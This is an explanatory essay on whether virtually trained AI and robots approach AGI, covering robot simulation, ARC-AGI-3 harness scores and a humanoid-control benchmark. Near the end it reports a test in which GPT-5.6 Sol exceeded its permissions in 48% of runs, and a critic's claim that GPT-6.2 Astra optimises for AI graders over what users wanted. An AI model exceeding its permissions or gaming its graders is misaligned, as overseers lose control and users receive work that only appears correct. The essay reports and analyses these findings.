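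Inaccuracy in the simulator is part of the remaining problem. Swift needed corrections from real flight, and the Rubik's cube hand improved when its simulated joints moved more like the real ones. But a simulator does not have to be accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which robots did better with models that were accurate near successful behaviour than with models that were uniformly accurate.

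Learning methods currently seem to limit robots more than simulators do. In FetchMan, the robot went from never succeeding to succeeding often when either the vision network or the command format was changed, with the same simulator. A bad simulator also can't explain π0.5's failures in new places. Hardware limits robots too, because motors lag, tendons break, and a robot that relies on cameras alone can't feel an object start to slip. No study here varied all three, so this ranking is a judgement and could change with the task.

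All of these robots' simulations relied on data from the real world. People measured the hands, matched the simulated cameras to real ones and recorded the flights. The results still count against the claim that each robot needs long physical practice of its own to acquire a physical skill. As with human text, they leave open the weaker claim that somebody or something with a body must have supplied the data.

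### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time for abstract reasoning. People find reasoning difficult because they are not very good at it, and the skills they find effortless rest on a great deal of inherited structure.

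The Rubik's cube hand shows the contrast between finding a solution and physically carrying it out. Ordinary software found the solution, and a network with 13,000 years of simulated practice finished turning the faces in two trials out of ten. The contrast persists in 2026. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, says that picking up a coffee mug involves geometry, hand movement and contact, and is "much more complex than just predicting the next word", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

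But the paradox no longer holds for all perception and movement. Computers recognise objects in photographs well, robots walk over rough ground, and Swift beat champion drone pilots. The paradox holds best for handling varied objects in unfamiliar places, which small children do routinely.

A lack of training data may also help explain Moravec's paradox. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition told an audience in Helsinki that this is the main obstacle in robotics, since nothing like the internet's store of text exists for robot movements, the Finnish site ETN reports. His company trains models on video game recordings, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Still, the improvement in *Zero-HLM* when simulated demonstrations increased from 100 to 800 suggests that data is at least part of the problem. This is compatible with Moravec's explanation, because a learner without the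 priors a child inherits through evolution needs more data to make up for them. If simulation can supply that data, the paradox describes a delay in robotics rather than a permanent limit on virtual training.

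## The strongest AI models of 2026: general work by systems without a body

The leading general-purpose AI models of 2026 do research mathematics, maintain large programs and operate computers, all without a body. They are the closest so far to a test of whether virtual training can produce AGI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, works out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need. But language models directing a simulated humanoid robot can steer it through a warehouse but can't put laundry into a washing machine. Several of the models' other weaknesses have more to do with memory and reliability than with the lack of a body.

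### What developers disclose about training

Developers first pretrain these models to predict text and other recorded data, then train them on tasks with reinforcement learning. For a programming task, the reward might depend on whether the code passes its tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act as people intend) went into the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models learn to reason privately before they reply or use a software tool. Google's documents for earlier Gemini models list web pages, code, images, audio and video among the training data.

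Developers disclose little beyond this. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in a 14-page document called a model card. In his newsletter review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the card's account of training as the usual variety of data and typical methods. Without full lists of the data, outsiders can't tell whether Astra, Argon or Anthropic's Claude models were trained on recordings of robots. Google builds robot models on top of Gemini, so it does have such recordings.

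A model that learned from robot recordings would still count as virtually trained, because the recordings show what another body did, as human videos do. Practice on a real robot would be different, but there is no sign that any of these general-purpose models had it.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, designed by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects and counting, so knowing many facts helps very little.

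ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so trying everything at random scores poorly. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this does not mean that every person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

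When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind these scores, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Astra may still have practised on similar games, since 25 are public and a developer could make more.

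### Two scores for one model

OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. That figure and the 62.7% come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes back its actions and determines what the model can remember.

ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but its private reasoning is discarded after each turn. If a model works out on turn 5 that a yellow tile opens a door but doesn't put this in its notes, it has to work it out again on turn 6. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls "compaction".

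ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%,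 both with the Standard harness, which still shows a very large improvement in about two months.

OpenAI had noticed the effect of memory with Sol in July. The official harness then discarded Sol's reasoning after each action and, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize later measured a similar improvement in Astra.

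This is the best evidence available on whether a missing body explains a weakness in these models. A better memory of its own actions and thoughts nearly tripled Sol's score, although its training stayed the same and it still had no body. Before that result, someone could reasonably have blamed Sol's failure on its having learned from text instead of from exploring a world.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. This seems overstated for ARC-AGI-3, because the two memory features are ordinary settings that OpenAI also uses in its products, and they contain no hints about the games.

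### How Astra played, and why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organization had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

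Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game, in which one line might record the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A further program checked its predictions against what it observed. The experiment shows Astra building and correcting a world model as it played, but it doesn't compare Astra with people, because the human testers had no such tools.

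The games therefore require a loop of acting and observing, which software alone provided. In some of them Astra also controls a piece that moves around the grid, which is about as simple as a virtual body can be. Perception is simple too, because the model receives each frame as text rather than as an image. Other games do require interpreting images, and OpenAI reports that Sol completed *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen.

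ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it still holds that view. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is true of few jobs. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra still falls well short of that.

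Astra was more efficient than people in the number of actions it needed, but not in cost. Its 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a 90-minute session, long enough for about nine games, would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. The comparison is rough because the price of using a model covers much more than electricity, but the difference is very large.

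### Mathematics, software and office work

Other tests cover work people do for a living. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports the Vals Index, which weights several kinds of professional work by their share of the American economy. OpenAI reported the mathematics score.

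| Kind of work | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Software engineering | FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Difficult academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% |
| Finance, law, tax and coding | Vals Index | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |

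Companies reported most of these figures for their own models, and they choose which results to publish. Scores on different tests are also not directly comparable. Still, similar models do well at very different kinds of work, unlike the systems that mastered Go or drone racing.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on for decades. According to Hindustan Times, Google's Chrome team used Argon to separate the code that handles web pages from about 6 million lines of older browser features, and did months of work in weeks. This is Google's account of its own product, but it shows the scale of software task that a company now gives to a model.

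The models can also do some spatial work. Live Science describes demonstrations in which Astra wrote code for three-dimensional designs, laid out circuit boards and turned digital models into places a user could explore. OpenAI picked the examples, so they show what Astra can do at its best, not how often it makes mistakes.

### Ten abilities and a missing memory

Benchmarks of professional work can miss a weakness if their tasks don't require the weak ability. In their 2025 definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately to find such gaps. Overall, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

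GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored 4 out of 10 for visual processing and 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and keep them. A body might help with vision, but GPT-5 lost more points on memory than on any other ability. Both scores predate Astra and its rivals, so they don't show how large these gaps are now.

Fellous and colleagues explain why memory is a problem for this kind of model. Animals learn on many timescales, from seconds to a lifetime, but a language model has only two. Pretraining is slow and changes the network's connections, while use is fast and doesn't change them. Attempts to let a model keep learning have tended to damage what it already knew, whereas people add new memories every day, mostly without losing old ones. Fellous and colleagues suggest that sleep helps the brain do this.

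Notes and compaction are a partial substitute. They let Astra learn during a game, much as AdA did in XLand, but what it learns stays in the record of that game, and its network does not change. An assistant that worked in an office for a year would have to rely on an ever longer set of notes. Fellous and colleagues think an embodied system needs, among other things, lasting memory and a persistent identity. However, a program could have both without a body, and a robot controlled by a language model would have the same difficulty as the office assistant.

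### A language model in charge of a humanoid

In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, which measures how well nine language models can direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes the test, in which the model writes and runs code to move the robot while a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save instructions for itself. The scored attempts then used scenes with a different layout and lighting.

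GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days before the benchmark, scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. These scores include credit for unfinished tasks. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, and it succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

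They did much worse at picking things up. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment, the models were told that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, still broke it at least once.

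Someone who believes in embodiment would predict roughly these failures, since text rarely conveys tacit knowledge such as how to grip an object. The models had learned what "fragile" means but still broke the dish, apparently because they lacked a physical skill that text about dishes did not provide.

The control system may also explain part of it. A language model takes time to write each piece of code, and the simulated robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving. A hand gripping a plate has to respond to a slip within a fraction of a second. If the robot had only its camera, it also couldn't feel the slip. With the same delays and no sense of touch, a person wouldn't get much help from a lifetime in a body.

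How well a model operates a robot can depend heavily on the controls it is given. The group Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Modified controls let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it then succeeded in 10 of 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. Ten attempts are few, but the model was the same in both cases, so its knowledge can't have been the only limit on its performance.

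The models are also improving quickly at this work. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 46.1 on the humanoid test, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 25 points higher less than three months later. Fable 5.2 scored almost twice Fable 5.1's 29.1. The newer models may write better code and plan better, or their developers may have added robot simulations to their training. Either way, the training would be virtual. But the companies don't disclose enough to tell which explanation is right, so the improvement doesn't show that skill with a robot comes from general ability alone.

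Models built for robots can be far more dependable at a single job. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting known parts is much easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, so the two results don't conflict.

### LeCun, Li and the case for world models

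LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He left Meta in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris to develop world models instead. ABC News reports that he thinks a world model enables an agent to "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs, similarly contrasts the statistical structure of text with that of space and time, which includes how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force.

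Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gives the example of someone who wakes up with a sore knee and walks a little differently. They don't need to think about it, because their nervous system has a general model of walking that adapts by itself. A language model that writes code for a robot has no comparably fast or general way to adapt.

Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 answers part of this criticism. Its programs for the maze game predicted the consequences of its actions and checked them, as LeCun says an agent must. So a model trained largely to predict text can build a world model when it needs one, at least for a game with exact rules. LeCun's supporters can reply that no short list of rules describes a wet sock, and the laundry result supports them. The disagreement may depend on whether a model that can write programs will be able to write, or call on, a good enough simulation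 of a sock, which nobody has shown yet.

LeCun and Li both run companies that sell their alternative, and OpenAI has at least as strong an interest in the opposite conclusion. More importantly, LeCun and Li object to training on text, not to the lack of a body, as LeCun does when he compares a child's data with a language model's. If they are right, the models of 2026 had the wrong kind of virtual training, and a different kind might still succeed.

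### Right on all five attempts

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they depend on similarity to their training data and can fail without warning on unusual problems. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported.

Developers' own results partly support him. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which a model uses real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts.

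To see what this could mean, suppose that every question is equally hard and that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on the others. Then

p⁵ = 0.625, so p ≈ 0.91.

If a model is right 91% of the time, a report that depends on ten of its answers will be entirely correct only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). But Astra's accuracy probably varies by question, and it may answer some correctly every time and others almost never. That would be better for users, who could learn which answers to check.

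In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user asked for. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other people's reactions, most of which he finds negative.

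Some of this behaviour has been dangerous as well as annoying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for users, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

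Better graders and more varied training tasks seem a more direct way to make a model reliable than giving it a robot body. Fellous and colleagues suggest that an agent that explores and changes a complex environment would acquire meaningful rewards and punishments, and that sensing pain or pleasure might guide its decisions. An animal gets hurt when it misjudges a jump, for example, but a chatbot faces no such consequence for inventing a figure. However, reinforcement learning already punishes mistakes in the sense that matters for training, provided that the grader detects them. If the grader rewards answers that merely look right, the model will learn to produce those. Having a body doesn't prevent this problem, since students also learn to write what examiners reward.

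### Which definitions the models approach

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people might later decide that AGI arrived around this time, and that "it might be about this model". Whether he is right depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

The models come closest to meeting definitions of AGI that count only cognitive work. They already exceed a well-educated adult in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition this is not enough, because strength in one ability can't make up for a zero in another. A model that can't retain what it learns from experience would lose up to 10 points, however good it became at everything else. To reach 100%, it would need a better memory but not the ability to handle physical objects.

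OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is harder to assess. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations (EconoTimes, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, it did report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal successor to GDPval. An improvement over an earlier model doesn't show that the new one outperforms people, and neither test covers plumbing or nursing.

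ARC Prize's tests are puzzles, but its definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, which, taken literally, includes physical skills such as laying bricks. The models are much further from this standard than their puzzle scores imply. They are also far from passing Nilsson's employment test or Wozniak's coffee test, which requires making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, since they can place only a few dishes in a simulated dishwasher.

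Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. If the difference is that an embodied system would adapt better over months of work in a changing environment, researchers could test for it, and today's models would probably do badly. If a simulated general intelligence could do everything an actual one could, no test of competence would distinguish them, and both would count as AGI.
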